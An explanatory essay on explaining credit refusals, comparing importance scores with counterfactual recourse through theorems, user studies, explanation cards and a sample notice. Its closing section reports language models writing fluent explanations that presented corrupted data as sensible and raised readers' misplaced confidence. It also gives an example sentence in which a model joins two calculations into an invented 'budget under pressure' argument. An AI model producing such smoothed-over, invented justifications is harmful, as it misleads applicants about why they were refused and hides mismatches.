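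If LIME's altered copies lie evenly on both sides of x, the slope of its fitted line is 2x, which is zero for a picture with no contrast. Fokkema and colleagues derive the same slope for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over random nearby points.

SHAP does worse. With a single factor, the importance score is the picture's score minus the average score. Pictures at −0.8 and 0.8 both score 0.64, so they get the same SHAP score, although one user has to darken the person in the picture and the other has to lighten them. Albini and colleagues' two people with similar scores had the same problem.

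Fokkema and colleagues also ran these methods on actual pictures, 53 grey versions of one icon with varying contrast. For one rejected picture, LIME with automatic division of the image pointed to a change that would have worked, as did three gradient-based methods. For another, the user only had to darken the background, but no method showed this. LIME with the person and background marked out by hand gave all the pixels the same large positive value, SHAP gave them all a barely noticeable negative value, and the rest gave them zero. These results would not have helped the user, because brightening or darkening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

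The nearest counterfactual has the opposite fault. Its advice always works if the person can move far enough, but it can change abruptly between people who are almost identical. A user at −0.01 is told to go down by 0.99, while a user at 0.01 is told to go up by 0.99. With two factors, more than two counterfactuals can be equally near. Fokkema and colleagues describe a model that refuses everyone inside a circle. Every point on the edge is equally near to the exact centre, and two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

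Hardly anyone sits exactly at a point where the advice changes abruptly, but Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing the problem, because everyone close to such a point has a counterpart with nearly identical features who gets very different advice. They expect this conflict between robustness and workable advice in most models that are at all complex, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared term added. If a designer has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues favor workable advice over robustness.

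### When the conflict disappears

The conflict can't arise if the approved records form a *convex* set, meaning that every record on a straight line between two approved ones is also approved. Each person then has only one nearest approved record, which moves smoothly as their own record changes. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for people who can change anything in their record, and extend the proof to people who face limits on what they can change, provided those limits also vary smoothly.

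The bank's formula meets the condition. If credit history is held fixed and distance is measured as a straight line in standard deviations, the applicant's nearest approved record has $1,180 more income a month and utilisation 16.4 points lower. If the applicant earned $3,900 instead of $3,800, they would need $1,120 more and a cut of 15.6 points. Following these directions always leads to approval, and a small change in the applicant's record never changes them abruptly. But they leave out credit history, the largest reason for the refusal, so a letter based on these scores would be incomplete even though the scores meet both demands.

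A small change to the scoring rule can remove the guarantee. Suppose again that the bank deducts 10 points from anyone with both a history under five years and utilisation above 45 percent. Two people each earn $5,600 a month. One has five years of history and 60 percent utilisation and passes with 46 points. The other has three years and 45 percent and passes with 45.5. A third person halfway between them, with four years and 52.5 percent, loses the 10 points and fails with 35.75.

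Limiting advice to one factor can bring the conflict back even without a penalty. Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly which models are affected when people can change only one factor, and a small variation on the loan example has the same structure. Suppose nobody can raise their income by more than $2,000 a month. Among people with three years of history:

- Someone who earns $3,200 and uses 30 percent of their limit can pass only by earning more. Paying off the cards completely would leave them a point short.
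- Someone who earns $3,800 and uses 60 percent can pass only by using less of their limit. A $2,000 raise would leave them 5 points short.

People who could do either, including the applicant, fall between these two. Somewhere among them, one-factor advice has to switch from income to utilisation, and it can't do so gradually without recommending no change at some point. The applicant is very close to the switch. At 50 percent utilisation, the website recommends earning $2,000 more. At 51 percent, the same raise would fall half a point short, so the website would recommend cutting utilisation to 10 percent. If it could combine changes, it would recommend the same raise and cutting utilisation by one percentage point.

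Fokkema and colleagues suggest two other workarounds, which they describe as preliminary. The first is to explain the decision with a more abstract factor. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, whether the person is lighter or darker than the background. The second is to return a set of directions instead of one. A user at −0.4 would learn that either darkening or lightening the person would work. An option can still appear or disappear when a user reaches the limit of what they can change, but the remaining advice no longer has to reverse. A bank could do the same by listing every change that would secure the loan.

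### What importance scores reveal about a change

A single set of scores might still help if people could use it to predict what a change would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether SHAP and similar methods allow this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024). One question they consider is how income affects the predicted probability of defaulting on a loan.

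Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. Both give an applicant 25 points, and both give 68 points on average. Earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score at the first lender and lower it at the second. The second case can happen with real models (Cheon and colleagues found a person whom a model would approve only at a lower income). The SHAP score for income is 25 − 68 = −43 at both lenders, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

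The theorem generalises this example. It applies to methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the gap between the person's output and the average output.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the person. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the person barely restricts its behaviour further away, where some of the reference data lie. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. The proof keeps the model fixed near the person and adjusts it elsewhere until the scores reach any chosen values, much as the two lenders reach the same average in different ways.

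Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores is reliably better than guessing. Suppose an analyst uses the scores to judge whether a raise would help, and correctly answers "yes" at least 80 percent of the time when it would. Then for some models where a raise would not help, the analyst correctly answers "no" at most 20 percent of the time. Ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would do just as well.

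This is a worst case over a class of models, so SHAP may still do better than chance on a particular one. But the failures also occur in ordinary models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes a simple class of polynomials for which the scores have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, and the problem also appears in neural networks trained on real data, including credit data. LIME and plain slopes, which are not complete and so fall outside the theorem, sometimes did better in those tests. Linear models don't have this problem because their behaviour near one person determines their behaviour everywhere.

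However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, in which scores for individual factors fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated factors. Scores for whole groups of factors can succeed in these cases. A bank that penalises a short credit history combined with high utilisation could similarly list the combination as one reason.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. To find out whether $2,000 more a month would secure the loan, the bank can change the income in the applicant's record and run the model once. Answering a broader question, such as whether more income generally helps people with similar records, takes many runs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to guarantee a reliable answer, a modest number for most credit models. Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness scores are a direct test of this kind.

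### Explanations that rule nothing out

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover counterfactuals, because counterfactuals don't divide up a gap between two outputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) applies the same test to both kinds of explanation. After the refusal, the applicant knows only that the model turns down a record like theirs, so any model that does this is still possible. An explanation rules out the models that would have produced a different explanation. It is *informative* if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of outputs than before for some sample of other records.

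The results depend on what the applicant already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Slope of the model at the person's record | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
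| Counterfactual proved to be the nearest | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP uses reference data from the whole population. But apart from the average output, an applicant's scores depend only on how the model treats records that share at least one value with theirs, such as an income of exactly $3,800. A deep enough tree can handle those records separately and assign any outputs to the rest. The theorem assumes that factors vary continuously, so exact matches almost never occur. Many credit records, however, contain whole numbers of years or payments, which make exact matches common.

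An additive model doesn't solve the problem by itself. SHAP correctly reports how many points an applicant gains or loses at 50 percent utilisation, compared with the average. But if the curve behind those points can be arbitrarily jagged, the applicant can't infer anything from this about the points at 49 percent. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations. Even with a thousand other people's letters, the applicant couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions with certainty.

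A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest gives the applicant more information, because it rules out every smaller change. If the bank can prove that a $2,000 raise is the smallest change that works, then smaller changes, such as a $1,500 raise or a cut in utilisation to 20 percent, would fail. Most search methods can't give this guarantee. Even with it, the applicant doesn't learn what would happen at $5,900 a month, since a complicated model could approve an income of $5,800 and refuse a slightly higher one.

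Günther and colleagues accept that an uninformative explanation can still give a useful hint to someone looking for bugs in a model, and that an informative one may be of no practical help. Their test covers only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and they leave merely probable conclusions to future work. Uninformative explanations are a problem in high-stakes decisions, where people want to rely on what they read. The bank can't supply missing information by wording an explanation more clearly, but it can add facts about the model, such as a limit on how fast its score can change.

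For the invented bank, one letter could serve both purposes if it included a few such facts. It could give the three importance scores and the average values, state that the applicant was 20 points short, and add that every factor counts at a constant rate. The applicant lost 2 points for earning $200 less than average, so each extra $100 is worth a point and $2,000 would close the gap. They lost 5 points for using 10 percentage points more of their limit than average, so a cut of 40 percentage points would also be enough. The letter would still give credit history as the main reason. It would work less well for someone with exactly average income, because their income score of zero would not show how much a raise would help. Readers would also have to do some arithmetic.

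### Keeping two explanations

These theorems don't show how many people a real lender's explanations would mislead. Fokkema and colleagues prove that troublesome models exist, and the other two results concern everything a broad class of models could do. A given credit model may avoid these problems, especially if its designers required the score to rise steadily with income and fall steadily with card use. The disagreement rates researchers have measured on trained models are better evidence of how often problems occur, and a lender can measure the rate for its own model.

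The theorems weaken the case for using one set of scores for both purposes. A bank can compute smooth scores for the letter and have the website search for a change that works, so neither explanation has to meet both of Fokkema and colleagues' demands. But in any model to which their theorem applies, smooth scores must fail to give a workable direction to at least one person for whom one exists. The website will give that person advice that works, so their two explanations must point in different directions, however much computing power the bank uses.

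The website's advice will also still change abruptly, which can affect whether the two explanations agree. At 50 percent utilisation, the applicant's letter and the website have no factor in common. At 51 percent, with raises still limited to $2,000, the letter would list the same two reasons but the website would recommend paying down the cards. The explanations would then agree, although the applicant's finances would be almost the same.

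## Which explanations help people act, and how to show two together

If a bank keeps both explanations, how it should present them depends on what people do with each one. Most user studies measure whether people like or understand an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) instead had people plan a second application and checked whether it would succeed.

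### The internship experiments

Participants played career counsellors to college students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor read feedback from the hiring manager, then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill. The plan had to make the student's next application succeed and let them apply as soon as possible, because they were struggling to pay the rent. A successful plan earned the counsellor 5 cents if it took two semesters and 1 cent if it took three.

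A logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the four skills made the hiring decisions. The feedback was either a reason list, which ranked the three skills with the largest weights, or a counterfactual, the nearest résumé that the model would accept. Neither took into account the timetable, which stood in for circumstances a lender can't see, such as childcare that prevents someone from working more shifts.

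A student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters on *aligned* timetables, but needed three on *misaligned* ones. Seven combinations of courses would lead to success, but only one fitted into two semesters, and the top skill on the reason list was not available until the second semester.

The first experiment compared reason lists with single counterfactuals, the second compared reason lists with a bar chart of the weights, and the third compared them with two counterfactuals side by side. Each participant used both kinds of feedback in their experiment, for different students. The times in the table are averages for successful plans only.

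| Experiment | Feedback | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | Reason list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 2 (100 people) | Reason list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| | Bar chart of weights | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 3 (102 people) | Reason list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |
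| | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |

The first experiment found no statistically significant difference in how often plans succeeded, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected single counterfactuals to produce more successful plans. Counterfactuals did lead to much faster plans on misaligned timetables, where about 90 percent of the successful plans based on a counterfactual took three semesters, compared with 47 percent of those based on a reason list. On aligned timetables, counterfactuals were slightly faster.

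The participants' comments help explain this. Most people who saw a counterfactual chose exactly the courses it implied. People who saw a reason list usually started with the top skill, and many moved on to the next one if the top skill would take too long. They also mentioned the student's deadline more often than people who saw a counterfactual.

Showing the size of each weight in a bar chart made no significant difference to success, and plans on misaligned timetables took slightly longer (p = 0.01). Some participants gave the top skill more courses because its bar was so long. One took two courses in astronomy because it was "almost double the importance of the others".

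Showing two counterfactuals did raise the success rate, by nearly 16 percentage points. In some of the third experiment's timetables, only one of the two counterfactuals could be finished in two semesters. People mostly picked that one, and their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with a reason list. But when both counterfactuals took three semesters, people generally followed one of them anyway, and some felt they had no choice.

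Whether that makes reason lists better depends on the cost of a delay compared with the cost of another refusal. Two counterfactuals raised success on every kind of timetable, so the overall success rates give a rough idea of what would happen to 100 students on misaligned ones:

| | Succeed after two semesters | Succeed after three | Refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason list | 46 | 26 | 28 |
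| Two counterfactuals | 4 | 84 | 12 |

The reason list would be better for a student facing eviction, and the counterfactuals for one who can wait one more semester but can't risk a second refusal.

The delay arose partly because Upadhyay and colleagues chose timetables on which the recommended courses would take longer. A search that accounted for the timetable would have recommended the faster plan. The researchers reply that no lender can know everything that matters to an applicant, so the misaligned timetables are more realistic. They also acknowledge that the data were artificial and that no participant had been refused anything. They treat the result as proof that counterfactuals *can* lead people to worse plans, but do not estimate how often this happens.

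### What the results imply for someone who gets both

Nobody in these experiments had both a reason list and a counterfactual for the same student while making a plan. Participants saw the two together only after the last task, when they were asked which format they preferred. The experiments therefore don't test the loan applicant's situation, though they suggest how the two explanations might complement each other.

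If the applicant can't earn $2,000 more because of childcare, the website's recommendation is useless and gives no hint of an alternative. The letter does, by listing card utilisation, but it doesn't specify how far utilisation has to fall. The website could supply that figure by offering a second recommendation.

The internship lists were also more useful than many lenders' letters would be. The student could improve every skill on them, and because each course cost the same and added one star, ranking the skills by weight put the skill with the greatest gain per course first. The same ranking determines the easiest advice for a linear model. A list made this way for the loan applicant, leaving out credit history, would put income first and utilisation second, matching the website. The bank's real letter puts credit history first, and a plan that starts there would make no progress for five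 years.

The counsellors also had some room for error, because the students needed at least three more stars and the counsellors could choose four courses. A counsellor with only a reason list could therefore use all four courses and have a fair chance of success. A borrower isn't given a set number of changes that suggests how much change is enough.

It is also possible that people who get both explanations would follow the recommendation and ignore the list, just as most people followed the recommendation when they got only a counterfactual. Researchers could test this by adding two conditions to the internship task. Counsellors would get both explanations in each condition, but in the second, the top reason on the list would be something the student couldn't change.

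### Other comparisons of the two types

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants took the lender's role and decided whether to approve eight loan requests. Some had no help, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with one of four types of explanation. Feature-importance explanations did not improve accuracy more than the other forms of help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort.

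Cau and Spano suggest combining several types of explanation so that each offsets the others' weaknesses, but they did not test a combination. Their result also transfers poorly to applicants, because a loan officer benefits from agreeing with a correct prediction, while a refused applicant has to work out what to do next.

In both studies, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. Most of the counsellors preferred counterfactuals even though reason lists led to faster plans, and the loan officers made better decisions with the explanations they found harder to understand. A bank that chose its notices by surveying customers might therefore choose less helpful ones.

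Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), tested ways of presenting each type of explanation to people without technical knowledge. One experiment explained the price of a car-insurance policy using a card for each factor that showed how much it had raised or lowered the price. Adding background about the model and about insurance raised satisfaction from 3.96 to 4.68 on a scale of 1 to 6. Scores on a test of understanding rose from 14.34 to 15.49 out of 22, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Letting people explore the explanation interactively also made them more satisfied but did not improve their understanding.

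Bove's other experiment used a loan application and had 112 participants. Those who saw several counterfactuals understood the explanation better and were more satisfied than those who saw only one. This agrees with the third internship experiment, although Bove measured understanding, not whether people could make a plan that worked. Bove did not put importance scores and counterfactuals in the same interface.

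### What readers wrongly infer

Showing two explanations may also give people more to misread. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to interpret predictions of who was at high risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four types of explanation, including a chart of importance scores and a counterfactual, and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation.

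Of the people shown the importance chart, 68 percent correctly judged the statement that could be checked against it. One statement that could not be checked was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk, because the chart showed how much each factor mattered but not in which direction. People often didn't realize that they couldn't tell from the chart whether this was true.

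Counterfactuals were harder to read but less misleading. Only 53 percent of people gave the correct answer about the statement that could be judged from the counterfactual. On the other statement, 39 percent recognised that they couldn't infer whether the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones. That was significantly better than for any other explanation, though guessing among the three answers would have produced 33 percent.

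People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. People who did well on statements that the explanations settled did no better than others on statements that the explanations left open. Clear explanations may therefore give people confidence in conclusions that don't follow from them.

The loan applicant could make either mistake, taking the letter as advice or the website as the reason for the refusal. The study doesn't show how common these particular mistakes would be, because its charts showed how important each factor was to the model overall, not for one person, and nobody saw two explanations of the same case.

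### Headings, marks and linking sentences

The simplest way to present two explanations is to head each with the question it answers, such as "Why did we refuse your application?" and "What would lead to approval?" Psychological research on causes and prevention suggests that people can distinguish the two questions. But headings may not be enough, because Xuan and colleagues put a short description of what each explanation showed next to it, and many people still read too much into the explanations. They suggest also stating each explanation's limits, which nobody has yet tested on a refusal letter. The bank could, for example, add "Improving these to the average may not be enough" below the reasons.

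A bank could also mark each reason as changeable or not, to warn applicants against plans that depend on changing their credit history. No experiment has measured the effect of such marks, but the case for them is strong, because Cheon and colleagues found that many reason lists contain no factor that could change the result by itself. The marks have to be specific. "Changing this alone could lead to approval" is more useful than "You can change this", which is true of card utilisation even for someone who would still be refused after paying off every card. The bank can check the more specific claim by running the model.

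If the advice doesn't address the top reason, one sentence can explain why. The evidence that people want this is thin, mainly a few comments in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues. But the sentence is easy to add, and it prevents reasonable suspicion about the mismatch.

### More than one recommendation

Offering several recommendations has the best evidence of all these proposals. It raised success in the internship task and understanding in Bove's loan experiment. It also suits people's differing preferences. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 people chose between pairs of recommendations for refused loan applications, and they picked the one with the smaller total change only about 64 percent of the time. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than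 borrow less. Another ranked credit score second among the factors they would choose to change, while a third ranked it last.

Choudhury and colleagues followed this with a two-day study of 41 people and built a model of how each person chooses. The model first rejects any recommendation that changes a factor by more than the person would accept. It then picks the one that takes the least effort, using weights learned from that person's own choices. It predicted their preferences correctly 84 percent of the time. Running a two-day study for every refused applicant would be impractical for a bank, but it could offer recommendations that rely on different factors and let people choose. The study measured which advice people liked and did not test whether they followed it.

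The number of recommendations matters less than the differences between them. The counsellors' two counterfactuals didn't save time when both had the same timetable problem. For the loan applicant, "earn $2,000 more" and "earn $1,900 more and use 2 percentage points less of your card limit" both fail if a raise is impossible. "Earn $2,000 more" and "cut utilisation to 10 percent" are real alternatives. A longer list would also reveal more about the model, which is why Upadhyay and colleagues stopped at two.

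If no change open to an applicant would lead to approval, the bank should tell them so, so that they don't treat the reason list as advice. How people take such news is unknown, since every student in the internship task could succeed. The bank also needs a method that can prove no successful change exists, because a search that finds none may have missed one. If waiting would eventually help, the bank can say when. Someone whose only shortfall is that their credit history is five years too short should learn that they could qualify in five years.

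### Checks before sending

A program could compare the two explanations before the bank sends them:

1. Run the model on every recommended record and confirm that it approves the loan.
2. Confirm that no recommendation relies on a factor marked as unchangeable.
3. Look for factors that appear in both the reasons and the advice. If there are none, add a sentence explaining why.
4. Compare directions. If a factor counted in the applicant's favour and the advice is to increase it further, say so.

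The last check would flag the case where the applicant already earns more than average, at $4,200 a month. The notice could then read, "Your income is slightly above average, but earning more would make up for your short credit history."

The bank doesn't need a user study to show that these checks find mismatches, because they compare factors, directions and decisions directly. But a mismatch is not necessarily an error, so the bank shouldn't change the reasons or the advice just to clear a flag.

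### Explanation cards

A recommendation that is correct today may fail by the time the applicant has followed it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose attaching the conditions under which an explanation holds. Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that:

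- more savings would also work
- the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
- a new job or more dependants might change the result

Applicants could not guess what the warning about the checking account tells them. Someone who opened a checking account along with the savings account could follow all of the bank's advice and still be refused again. To write such a card, the bank has to find a range around the recommended record within which the model always approves. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a range of this kind rules out some possible models. The range could still be too narrow to be useful, but applicants could see that from the card.

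The loan applicant's card would show that an income of $5,800 a month or more is enough as long as credit card utilisation stays at or below 50 percent. It could also show that each further year of credit history reduces the income needed by $400, which would link the advice to the main reason in the letter more clearly than a heading would.

Günther and colleagues designed a separate SHAP card for doctors. It plots the scores of the 50 most similar patients. For each factor, two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when that factor varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor can't use the scores to judge what a change would do. In an additive model like the bank's, the two lines would coincide. The researchers accept that this card is more technical than the counterfactual one and hope others will find simpler versions.

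A program can produce the cards by filling text templates with calculated values. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards reduce misreading. Their loan card opens by saying that the system refused the loan "because you do not have savings", which presents the factor in the counterfactual as the reason. If the bank used the same wording, it would tell the applicant that their income was the reason for the refusal, when it was not a main reason. To show both explanations, a card for recommendations needs a separate place for the reasons.

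### A notice for the loan applicant

The following notice puts most of these proposals together:

> *Why did we refuse your application?*
>
> These two things counted most against you when we compared you with the average applicant:
>
> - Your credit history is 3 years long. The average is 12 years. Only time can change this.
> - You use 50% of your card limit. The average is 40%. You can change this, but reaching the average would not be enough.
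>
> *What would lead to approval?*
>
> Either of these changes would be enough if nothing else gets worse:
>
> - earning at least $5,800 a month, which is $2,000 more than now
> - using no more than 10% of your card limit
>
> You can also combine smaller changes, such as earning $4,800 a month and using 30% of your limit.
>
> Income was not a main reason for our decision, because yours is close to average. We mention it because a higher income can make up for a short credit history. In a year, your history will be longer and $5,400 a month would be enough.
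>
> These figures follow our current rules, which may change. If any details above are wrong, please tell us.

The notice keeps the reasons from the original letter, in the same order, and changes neither calculation. It contains the website's advice and adds the alternative that matches the letter. The sentence about income addresses the mismatch. The notice also gives applicants their own figures, which lets them spot errors.

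The notice has some drawbacks. It is several times longer than a list of two reasons, and a reader who skims it may remember only the $5,800. It also reveals that the bank treats $2,000 of monthly income as equal to 40 percentage points of card utilisation, and a year of history as equal to $400. A careful reader could use this to work out the bank's whole formula, apart from its scale. A bank worried about this could hide the weight on credit history by leaving out the sentence about next year.

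A notice like this is also easier to write for an additive model. If the effect of income depended on the other factors, the bank would have to check each combination separately.

### Notices written by language models

A language model could combine the two sets of results into one readable text adapted to each applicant. Several research systems already write such texts for importance scores or counterfactuals, and people and automated graders often rate the texts highly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated texts also help readers make better judgements.

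The experiments used forecasts of one household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of the forecasts from SHAP scores, using a method that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two models then served as the readers. In one task, they estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 41.7 percent of the time when they had the data and the SHAP scores, and 39.2 percent when they also had the written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five experiments.

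In another experiment, some readers got an explanation written for a different week. They were about as accurate as those with the right explanation or with none. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, though the increase for the wrong one narrowly missed statistical significance. Having a fluent explanation seems to have affected readers' confidence more than its content did.

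The most worrying result came from forecasts based on corrupted data. The readers recognised 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanation, but only 15 percent when they had one. The writers had described the corrupted data as if they made sense, which reassured the readers.

Human readers might respond differently, and Lukassen and colleagues say that studies with people are the necessary next step. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are also much weaker than current models, which may be better at noticing when something is wrong. Still, the experiment identifies a risk for any system that asks a language model to merge a reason list with a recommendation. The model's task is to produce a coherent text, and a mismatch makes the text less coherent. The easiest solution is to smooth it over:

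> Your short credit history and high card use suggest that your budget is under pressure, so we recommend increasing your monthly income to $5,800.

The factors and the figure are all correct, but the bank's formula contains nothing about a budget under pressure. The word "so" joins two separate calculations into an invented argument. An applicant who reads this sentence has no reason to suspect a mismatch, and is worse off than someone who sees two conflicting lists and asks the bank about them.

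Automatic checks can catch some errors. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) uses one small language model to write three drafts explaining a counterfactual and another to combine them. The model also fills in a form with the old and new values of every factor that changed. A program compares the form with the true values and calculates how many factors are right and how many texts have no errors.

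This would catch a notice that gave the target income as $8,500, but not the invented argument, because every value in that sentence is correct. The program also checks only the form, on the assumption that a model that fills it in correctly has described the changes correctly in the text. A merged notice would need further checks that each factor appears under the right question and that the text adds no new causes.

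For a notice as short as the applicant's, a bank can avoid the problem by using a template for the reasons, the recommendations and the sentence that connects them. A language model could still translate the finished notice or answer questions about it. If the applicant asks whether $5,000 a month and 30 percent utilisation would be enough, the language model should run the bank's formula and report the result, which is 47 points and an approval.
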